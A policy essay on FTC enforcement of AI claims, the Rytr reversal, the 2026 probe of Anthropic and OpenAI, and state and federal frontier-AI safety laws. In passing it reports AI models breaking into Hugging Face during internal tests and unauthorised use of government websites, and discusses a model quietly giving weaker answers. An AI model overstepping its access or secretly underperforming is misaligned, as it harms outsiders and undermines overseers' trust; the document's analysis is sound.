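Workado was one of a series of companies the FTC has accused of misleading customers about AI. In September 2024, near the end of the Biden administration, the agency announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* notes that three of them involved business opportunities that promise buyers an income, a familiar kind of fraud. Under President Trump, the Commission has kept bringing cases over false AI claims, but it has changed its policy on tools that customers might misuse and on state AI laws.

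### What companies claimed their AI could do

Most of these cases ended in settlements, in which a company normally neither admits nor denies the charges. The details below are therefore mostly the FTC's allegations, which no judge has tested.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had not tested whether the chatbot's legal documents and advice matched a human lawyer's, and had not hired lawyers to check their quality. In letters to people who commented on the settlement, the FTC said it had also charged DoNotPay with claiming it could check a small business's website for violations of federal and state law using only the customer's email address, and with advertising features that subscribers did not get. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's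 limits. It may not advertise that a product performs like a human professional unless it has evidence.

Some of the FTC's cases involved companies that promised buyers they would earn money. Ascend Ecom charged customers tens of thousands of dollars to set up online shops and claimed that its AI tools would help the shops earn thousands of dollars a month in passive income. The FTC estimated that customers lost at least $25 million. In a 2025 settlement, the owners accepted a judgment for that amount, part of it suspended because they could not pay, and a permanent ban on selling business opportunities. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which had told small businesses that its conversational AI could replace sales and customer-service staff, and had also sold them the chance to make money by reselling the product. According to the FTC, some buyers lost as much as $250,000 and the company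 failed to honour its refund guarantees.

The cases against these schemes produced much larger sums than the other cases, partly because the schemes fell under existing FTC rules on business opportunities and telemarketing, which make refunds easier to win.

**Detecting or identifying things accurately.** Evolv sold AI-powered security scanners to schools and stadiums, claiming they would detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In October 2022 a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. The school raised the scanner's sensitivity, which produced a false-alarm rate of about 50 per cent. Evolv paid nothing under its November 2024 settlement, but had to let certain schools cancel their contracts.

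IntelliVision claimed that its facial-recognition software was among the most accurate on the market, was trained on millions of faces, and had no racial or gender bias. The FTC alleged that the training images showed only about 100,000 people. It also cited independent, published tests by NIST, in which the algorithms IntelliVision submitted did not rank among the top 100 as of December 2023.

accessiBe advertised that its AI plug-in could make any website meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard for serving disabled users. The FTC said that the plug-in could not do this and that the company had presented paid reviews as independent opinions. In January 2025, accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million.

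In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 for deceiving advertisers who bought their AI marketing service, "Active Listening". The firms claimed that the service targeted advertisements using conversations picked up by people's devices, but they did not have this technology.

| Type of claim | Company | Money | Other main result |
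|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work | DoNotPay | $193,000 | Warning to past subscribers |
| Earnings | Ascend Ecom | $25 million judgment, partly suspended | Ban on selling business opportunities |
| Earnings | Air AI | FTC sought refunds | Lawsuit filed August 2025 |
| Detection | Evolv | None | Some schools could cancel contracts |
| Detection | Workado | None | Evidence needed for accuracy claims |
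| Identification | IntelliVision | None | Evidence needed for claims about accuracy and bias |
| Legal compliance | accessiBe | $1 million | Evidence needed for compliance claims |
| Ad targeting | Cox Media Group and two others | $930,000 | Final orders in August 2026 |

None of these cases concerned a frontier developer's claims about safety.

### Rytr and the misuse of tools

The FTC's fifth target in September 2024, besides DoNotPay and the three business-opportunity sellers, was Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. One feature could turn a few words from a user into a detailed customer review containing specifics the user had never supplied. Some users generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews.

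All five commissioners supported the case against DoNotPay, but they split three to two over Rytr. The Democratic majority charged Rytr with giving others the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, and with an unfair practice. Rytr settled by agreeing not to offer any service for generating reviews or testimonials. The two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. Ferguson argued that the majority's theory would equally condemn makers of pencils, printers or smartphones, since a fraudster can use any of these to write a false advertisement.

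Ferguson became chair in January 2025. That July, the White House told the FTC in its AI Action Plan to review existing orders and try to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, its first action to carry out that instruction, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. By then, Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, were the only members of the five-seat Commission, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025).

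They explained their decision in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. A company can be liable for supplying the means of deception in at least three situations, they wrote, and the complaint against Rytr fitted none of them:

- **The supplier creates deceptive marketing material** that sellers then show to consumers. The Commission had alleged only that Rytr's customers might create such material.
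- **The product is inherently deceptive.** Rytr's feature had an honest use, because a customer could edit its draft into a true review.
- **The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law.** The Commission had not alleged that Rytr knew this, or even that anyone had published one of the reviews.

The unfairness charge failed for similar reasons. Nobody had shown that the reviews injured consumers or were likely to do so. The 2024 majority had asserted that the feature had little or no legitimate use, even though it described how the feature helped people write reviews quickly.

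The reversal was probably right on the evidence in the complaint, which did not identify any fake review that a consumer could have read. Ferguson's comparison with pencils is less convincing, because Rytr's tool, unlike a pencil, can invent details about a product the user has never tried. Someone who asks for 5,000 different reviews of the same moving company is unlikely to edit them all into honest accounts. The FTC might have made a good case if it had traced those reviews to the websites where they appeared and shown that Rytr knew about them. It could also pursue Rytr's customers under a separate FTC rule on fake reviews, which took effect in October 2024.

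The decision distinguishes fairly clearly between what a company claims and what its customers do. Suppose a firm sells software that imitates voices, and a criminal uses it to impersonate someone's daughter. If the firm had advertised that nobody could clone a voice without the speaker's consent, the FTC could charge it over the false claim. Without such a promise, the FTC would have to show that the case fit one of the three situations, perhaps because the firm had ignored repeated complaints about that criminal. Ferguson and Meador cited the DoNotPay case as the kind the agency would continue to bring.

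Law firms read the decision as a limit on future cases. Hogan Lovells expects the agency to require evidence of harm to consumers before calling a practice unfair (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*), and Parker Poe thinks the decision rules out theories that depend mainly on speculative misuse by others (*FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*, 2025). But no court examined the original order or its cancellation, because Rytr consented to both. A later Commission could return to the 2024 theory and would only have to explain why it had changed position again.

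### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC's first known investigation into the safety incidents of 2026 began that summer. At the end of September, the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the inquiry also covers METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, each more than 50 pages long. The demands cover documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The request for marketing materials suggests that staff may compare what the companies told customers about safety with the companies' own records, as they did with Workado's accuracy figure. On 26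 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency's spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received such demands, without naming them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC had announced no complaint against either developer by then, and an investigation can end without one.

The investigation may look inconsistent with the Rytr decision. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* traces how Ferguson went from defending a maker of AI tools to insisting that companies answer for what their agents do. At a Reuters event on 25 September, Ferguson objected to describing agents as if they were people, which he thought could help companies escape responsibility. He argued that if a person tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about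 the tool?"

The two positions are compatible because a customer would have committed the misuse in Rytr, while OpenAI itself was running the models that broke into Hugging Face. Ferguson still has to connect such an incident to consumers, through either a misleading claim or an injury that meets the unfairness test. Zweifel-Keegan argues that Ferguson's remark that "audit trails tell the real story" creates a de facto federal standard for record-keeping. But a chairman's remark at a conference does not oblige companies to keep good logs, though they would be wise to do so.

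States have moved faster than the FTC. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, alleging that the company had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

Securities law separately protects Anthropic's investors. On the day of the testimony demands, the company was presenting its planned stock-market listing to investors, and it had warned them that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, has brought its own cases over false AI claims. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. In January 2025 the SEC charged Presto Automation with misleading claims about its drive-through ordering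 system, which relied heavily on human workers. It did not fine Presto, partly because of the company's finances. Three months later the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that contractors were making by hand. Unlike the FTC, the SEC can seek penalties for a first offence. None of those companies was a frontier developer, but once a developer sells shares to the public, investors can also sue it over a materially false statement about safety in its registration documents.

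### The order against state AI laws

Trump's Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 aims to replace differing state AI laws with a single, light national policy. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so this one pressures states through lawsuits and federal funding. As the order required, the Attorney General set up a task force in January 2026 to sue states over their AI laws. The task force must persuade a court that a federal statute or the Constitution overrides each law. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and deny the states that have them some of the money left over from a $42.5 billion broadband programme. It told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants, though they can attach only conditions that Congress has allowed. The most visible change so far is in Colorado, which has repealed and replaced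 the AI law that the order criticised by name. The order may have contributed, but Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law in August 2025 after months of complaints from business.

The FTC had to explain how Section 5 applies to AI and when it overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The theory is that such a law forces a developer to deceive its customers, which federal law forbids. The original Colorado law required measures against algorithmic discrimination, such as a hiring program that unfairly rejects applicants of one race. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that the law did not expressly require anyone to build ideological bias into a model.

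The order gave the FTC 90 days, until 11 March 2026. The agency published a proposal on 1 July.

### The proposed statement on accuracy

The Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The statement argues that AI companies advertise their systems as trying to give the best possible answer, so people reasonably believe the systems aim to be truthful and accurate. A company that secretly steers its system's answers toward some other goal may therefore be deceiving them.

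Spencer Fane lists the agency's examples of steering: adjusting factual answers to fit an ideology, building in "equity" goals, and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the agency distinguishes deliberate steering from hallucinations, the false statements that models produce by mistake. A company that changes its outputs to obey a state law could still be liable, because in the agency's view federal law overrides state law where the two conflict.

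Executive Order 14319 sets a neutrality rule for government purchases, and the proposal would apply a similar idea to the answers that companies give everyone else.

Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* calls this a significant new theory, because it extends deception law from what a company says about its product to how the company designs it. The Workado case depended on a percentage that anyone could check with a test, whereas a case under the proposed statement would depend on what the FTC says users expect and on a judgment about which of a model's answers are accurate.

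Accuracy is often hard to define. In *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen argues that the proposal misunderstands how companies build AI systems. A newly trained language model predicts plausible text and has no neutral setting that reports the truth. Developers make it useful by training it toward some answers and away from others. For example, suppose a hiring model has learned from a company's past decisions. Changing its outputs to reduce racial disparities could make it better at finding good employees if those decisions were prejudiced, but worse if they were fair. The FTC would have to know whether the decisions were fair before it could say that the change suppressed accuracy.

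The theory could also affect safety measures. A model that openly refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen does not deceive the user, but quietly giving a weaker answer comes close to the agency's description of deception, because the model steers away from the user's goal without saying so. A developer could reduce the risk by publishing a general notice that it limits such answers.

Disclosure also weakens the argument that Section 5 overrides state laws. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that a company may be able to avoid deception by truthfully describing its model's aims. If so, a developer could comply with both a state law and Section 5 by telling its customers what it had changed. Courts are reluctant to find that federal law overrides a state law when a company can comply with both. The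 FTC would have to show that no realistic notice would be clear enough, or that the state law obstructs a broader purpose of Congress. Section 5, a general ban on deception passed decades before computers, offers little evidence of such a purpose for AI.

The agency's opinion would carry limited weight in court. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes a policy statement as normally the least binding kind of agency guidance, and calls it curious that the FTC asked for comments on one. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's claim, in the introduction to a rule, that its drug labels overrode state injury lawsuits. But even without losing in court, a cautious developer facing a vague federal threat might drop a safeguard against discrimination that a state wanted it to keep.

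Opponents of the proposal include groups that usually support the FTC's consumer work. EPIC (2026) argues that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a state law written to protect consumers, and that the agency has no authority to override such laws. In a joint comment, the digital-rights group EFF (2026), Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future argue that the First Amendment bars the Commission from deciding which AI answers are accurate enough, and they fear that officials could use a vague standard to pressure developers informally. Keith Fentonmiller objects in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) that the agency has not identified any false advertisement or deceived customer.

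The First Amendment objection is strong when the government would judge answers about politics. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media feeds, the Supreme Court indicated that a state may not alter private speech to achieve its own idea of ideological balance. The FTC's better argument is that the amendment does not protect false advertising. If a developer promised "no political filtering" and secretly filtered, the agency could bring an ordinary deception case without a new policy.

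The statement was still a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC had apparently not issued a final version by early December.

### Presidential control of the Commission

Congress designed the FTC to be partly independent of the president. It has five seats, and no more than three commissioners may come from one party. By law, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935.

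In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of those faults. The reason given in their dismissal letters was that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", as NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies* reports. Both sued. A district court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement and dismissed Bedoya's claims after he resigned, but the Supreme Court suspended the reinstatement order while it considered the case, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

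On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court held that the limits on removing FTC commissioners violate the Constitution, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The decision affects other agencies that Congress set up the same way. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Chief Justice Roberts mentioned federal courts and the Federal Reserve as bodies that might not exercise executive power. In a separate decision the same day, the Court did not let Trump fire a member of the Federal Reserve's board.

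The ruling changed little in AI policy, because the Commission was already following White House instructions. To carry out a White House plan, it had cancelled its order against Rytr six months earlier, and it was already working on the statement that Trump had ordered. But a commissioner who objects to such an instruction can no longer rely on the statute to keep the job. Ferguson also co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials formed in autumn 2026. In October the group responded to Anthropic's unauthorised use of government websites by announcing that all AI companies must immediately report and fix such incidents. An announcement cannot create a legal duty, but companies have reason to take this one seriously because Ferguson also runs an agency that is investigating them.

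Defenders of the ruling can fairly argue that voters should be able to hold someone responsible for how the FTC uses its broad powers. A president who wanted stricter enforcement against AI companies could also get it without waiting for commissioners' terms to end. But a president could also use an investigation to punish a company that had opposed him. Anthropic told investors that it expected disproportionate scrutiny from the government, and Curi treats the testimony demands as apparent confirmation. The demands are weak evidence on their own, because OpenAI received a similar demand for documents and both companies had reported serious incidents. The FTC would still have to prove its case, and a company could argue in court that officials were retaliating against its speech, as Anthropic did with some success against the Pentagon.

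The loss of the minority seats may matter almost as much as the power to fire commissioners. When the agency announced the Rytr case in 2024, the public could read two commissioners' detailed objections the same day, and those objections later became the basis for cancelling the order. In July 2026, both of the Commission's members voted to propose its statement on AI accuracy, and there was no Democratic commissioner to write a dissent.

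## Whether deception law can stand in for a federal AI safety law

The FTC's AI cases so far concern what products can do. Frontier developers also publish safety policies, which describe the tests they run and the findings that would make them add safeguards. If a developer broke its own policy, the FTC could treat the policy as a false statement to customers. On this view, the country already has a kind of AI safety law, because the FTC can use Section 5 of the FTC Act to hold each company to the rules it wrote for itself.

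### The case for relying on Section 5

Within days of the White House commitments of July 2023, a law-firm commentary, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023), pointed out that the FTC can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, whether the promise is in a blog post or a privacy policy. According to the commentary, two of the eight commitments were specific enough to enforce at once: testing for a list of risks, and publishing what a system can and cannot do. State attorneys general have nearly identical powers. FTC staff have similarly warned that companies selling access to models must keep commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", as reported in MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*.

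Congress would not have to define a frontier model for deception law to apply. A threshold such as 10²⁶ operations goes out of date as training methods improve, but deception law covers false statements about safety tests regardless of how much computing power the model used. It also covers a small firm that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model. In comments published by the policy group TechFreedom on the FTC's accuracy proposal, Sayyed (2026) treats it as settled that AI has no exemption from Section 5.

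A developer can also write a more detailed standard than a legislature would and revise it in weeks, so the standard can fit the company's own models and risks. But the company also decides how demanding the standard is.

### What privacy enforcement achieved

The United States has tried this approach before. Congress never passed a general consumer privacy law, so from the late 1990s the FTC enforced the privacy policies that companies posted on their websites. It also brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. Joining was voluntary, but a company that falsely claimed to comply was deceiving people. A developer that advertised its compliance with the September 2026 accord would be in much the same position.

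Scholars found that this enforcement changed companies' behaviour. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog's *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) showed that nearly all the cases had settled, leaving hardly any court rulings. Companies' lawyers studied the settlements as if they were precedents, and the FTC gradually moved from enforcing particular promises towards general standards of good practice. Leading corporate privacy officers interviewed for Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan's *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011) described the threat of FTC action as one reason their companies took privacy seriously, along with state laws requiring disclosure of data breaches.

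Those state laws complicate the precedent because they imposed a duty that no company had promised to accept. Deception law also did little to limit how much data companies collected. A company could collect nearly everything and comply by disclosing it in a long policy that few customers would read. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that a typical American would need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website they visited.

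Companies paid large penalties only after breaking orders they had accepted in earlier FTC settlements. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012, and Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019. The FTC also asked Congress several times for a general privacy law, which suggests it did not think enforcing companies' promises was enough.

### A promised test that a developer skips

Suppose a frontier developer promises on its website, "We test every model for help with biological weapons before release." The company then releases a cheaper version of an existing model without running that test, because its engineers expect the same result as before.

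The representation is express. The company might argue that "every model" meant every major model, but a customer who sees the new version sold under its own name could reasonably take "every" literally. Even if the company had asked the new version twenty questions in an afternoon, the FTC could argue that "test" implies a method experts would accept.

Materiality would be more contested. The FTC would start with a presumption in its favour, and a hospital or bank might well ask for such a test before signing a contract. But the company could try to rebut the presumption with evidence that people who use its chatbot for homework had never heard of the policy. The FTC would have an easier case if the sentence appeared in advertising than on page 40 of a technical document.

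The tense of the promise also matters. "We will test our next model" is not false when the company says it, provided the company intends to run the tests. "We test every model" becomes false once the company releases an untested model, and new customers can keep reading it while the page stays up. A company that deleted the sentence before the release would have a better defence, at least against people who subscribed afterwards.

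The FTC could probably win this case. It could use a civil investigative demand to get the test logs, which no customer or journalist could do. But its usual remedy would be an order against further misstatements, and a first offender would normally pay no civil penalty. The model could stay on sale, and the company could comply with a typical order either by running the test or by no longer claiming that it does.

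### METR and the August risk report

Real safety statements are seldom as clear as the one in that example. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its research was significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported at the time that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's products and systems.

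The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a model crosses the threshold when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and research automation is a plausible cause.

Anthropic gave METR, the nonprofit evaluator, a private version of the report and a good deal of internal data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly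 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed the equivalent section of the February report and expected Anthropic to update the public version.

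The August statement is a useful test of how well Section 5's ban on deceptive claims fits this kind of disagreement. METR did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any law, and nothing published so far establishes a breach.

**The statement is factual, but only partly checkable.** A twofold speed-up is a numerical threshold, unlike a promise to be responsible, and 1.97 is below it. But the gap is only 1.5 per cent, and nobody can measure research speed that precisely. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the main benchmark estimate was about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The FTC could argue that a confident "not yet" was misleading when the company privately thought "yes" was plausible. Anthropic could answer that it published its honest central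 judgement. METR's October findings could not settle the matter, because they draw on later models and the FTC would have to judge the August statement by what Anthropic knew in August.

**Few consumers were likely to read the report.** Anthropic wrote it for regulators, researchers and other specialists, and it runs to 186 pages. That would not necessarily defeat a deception case, since the FTC has enforced many privacy policies that customers never read. But those policies described what would happen to the customer's own data, and a subscriber has no similar personal stake in how fast Anthropic develops its next model.

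Materiality is the weakest element. A customer probably wouldn't cancel a Claude subscription because research inside the company had sped up by 2.0 times rather than 1.9. The number matters much more to investors and to a government deciding how soon it needs new rules. Anthropic told investors in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Securities law, which protects investors, would therefore suit a dispute over this number better than Section 5.

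The public also cannot judge who was right. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

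### Where enforcement of promises runs out

The FTC can't accuse a developer of breaking a promise if the developer has published nothing. It can sometimes argue instead that a company told only half the truth, and its staff have warned AI companies that omissions may matter as much as promises. The agency's July proposal on accuracy, which Inside Privacy describes as focused on undisclosed objectives, goes further. By similar reasoning, a future Commission could argue that selling a powerful model implies that it has undergone some basic safety testing. Arnold & Porter notes that no court has tested the proposal's preemption theory, and that the uncertainty could extend to companies' internal commitments on responsible AI.

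The FTC has long been wary of treating complete silence as deception. International Harvester made tractors that could spray hot fuel at a farmer who opened the fuel cap, and for years it did not adequately warn its customers. In 1984 the Commission found this unfair but not deceptive, because the company had made no statement about the hazard for a warning to correct.

The FTC's power over unfair practices is a better tool than deception law against a developer that has made no safety claims, and the agency has already used it on AI. In 2023 it charged the pharmacy chain Rite Aid with unfairly using facial recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves, and the company accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. The shoppers had not relied on any promise, but the FTC could point to people whom staff had followed, searched or accused. For a model that might help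 someone make a pathogen, the FTC would have to show that substantial injury was likely before anyone had been hurt, which is hard when the risk is a small chance of an enormous disaster. It would also have to weigh that injury against the model's benefits.

Even a successful unfairness case may not produce a workable safety rule. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain a reasonable data-security programme, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. An order requiring "reasonable" testing of frontier models could fail for the same reason. To write a more specific order, the FTC would need the technical standards that a safety statute would normally supply.

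**Vague promises** are hard to enforce for a similar reason. In the 2023 commitments, companies used words such as "developing" and "prioritizing", which leave a lot of room for interpretation. The FTC can judge a carefully drafted statement by the overall impression it gives an ordinary customer, as it has done with obscure privacy policies, but the statement must still make a definite claim. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that favours light regulation, examined what the major AI providers tell users and concluded that the FTC might have no viable case under its accuracy proposal. Its analysis concerned slanted answers, not safety, but a prosecutor would have the same trouble with a sentence like "we take safety seriously".

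Some of the most serious risks arise before a model has any customers. An unreleased model can help design its successor for months, and OpenAI's models were undergoing internal tests when they broke into Hugging Face. A developer that says nothing publicly about an internal model has made no claim about it to consumers. If the model injures outsiders, the FTC could try an unfairness case on behalf of the people and small businesses affected. But the FTC would have no consumer injury to plead if the model only became more dangerous inside the company.

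Timing is another problem. The FTC can bring a deception case before anyone is hurt, but it usually has to learn of the conduct first. Workado stopped making the claims described in the FTC's complaint in August 2024, and the final order took effect a year later. Companies can release several generations of frontier models in that time. A case can deter other companies, but the FTC has no routine way to examine a model before release.

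Companies may also respond by promising less. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research shortly before the August report, according to the report's contents list. The change may have been an improvement, since thresholds can be badly designed, but Section 5 would not stop a developer from loosening a threshold as long as it told people. The FTC has objected when a company applied a looser privacy policy to data it had already collected. A promise about future models is easier to withdraw, because customers have not yet received or given up anything in return.

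Relying on deception law could hurt candid companies most. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an independent writer's review of the August document, credits Anthropic with disclosing a lot of alarming information that it could have withheld. Anthropic also let METR compare the public and private versions. A developer that published two paragraphs and let in no outside evaluator would have given investigators much less to contradict. Customers and investors may still press companies for detail, but a law requiring every developer to publish is more reliable.

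### California's and New York's statutes

Two states have passed such laws. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws place their main duties on large frontier developers.

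| Duty | Section 5 of the FTC Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Follow the published plan | Only if breaking it would mislead consumers about something material | Yes | Yes |
| Plan for risks from models used inside the company | No | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious safety incidents to the government | No | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
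| Make no false statements about safety | Yes, if they are material to consumers | Yes, on catastrophic risk, with a good-faith exception | Yes |
| Protect staff who report dangers | No | Yes | No separate protection |
| Get approval before release | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | Usually none | $1 million | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations |

California's law requires a developer to follow its own policy. Failing to do so is itself a violation, so the state does not have to find a misled customer. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Because that ban is not limited to consumers, it suits a document like Anthropic's risk report better than Section 5 does. The law exempts statements that are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, which would protect many honest disagreements over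 an uncertain estimate.

Unlike deception law, the statute also requires a large developer to explain in its plan how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and to regularly send the state summaries of its assessments.

SB 53 also has weaknesses. A company still decides how strict its plan is and can revise the plan if it publishes the change and its reasons. A $1 million penalty is small for a frontier developer. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer. Section 5 has no such threshold, so it could apply to a false claim about a model outside California's definition.

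The state and federal laws therefore work better together than alone. A state can require a developer to publish a plan, and the FTC can then treat false claims about that plan as deception. Section 5 itself does not prevent this. TechFreedom (2026) argues that the section's text does not override any state law, and that state consumer laws stand unless they conflict with it so directly that the two cannot both apply.

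Congress could still override the state laws. Several proposals would do so while sparing "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws that do not single out AI. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* concludes that a court would probably not consider SB 53 generally applicable, because it imposes duties specifically on AI companies. State bans on deceptive advertising would probably qualify. If Congress passed a broad override and imposed few federal duties, deception law might be the main remaining way to hold developers to their safety claims.

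### The federal bills of 2026

The most developed proposal in the House is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its requirements increase with the size of the developer and include risk-management plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk. The bill would deal with silent companies and make the September accord's outside audits compulsory for the developers it covers. The sponsors also want uniform national standards to replace differing state rules, so California and New York could lose some of their powers.

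The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, is aimed at emergencies. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the Department of Homeland Security could intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model carries out a risky action its developer did not intend. The FTC lacks this power. The definition would need care, because it could also cover minor errors, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder. A shutdown order would also do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

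The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is a discussion draft, a text that its backers circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The Congressional Research Service says it sets out frameworks for transparency and assessment and for security testing of frontier models. The Service contrasts the draft with an older House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment.

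By September, senators were considering stronger powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. A duty of care would require developers to take reasonable precautions whether or not they had promised any. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that include a federal role in testing, according to *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (Roll Call, 2026).

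The main disagreements are over who sets the standards and what happens to state law. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, consumer and AI-safety groups asked for standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They complained that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies are keeping "even their own commitments". The Center for American Progress would let a president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, but only with public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Developers have a fair reason to want one national rule, since different state deadlines for reporting the same incident create work without obviously making anyone safer.

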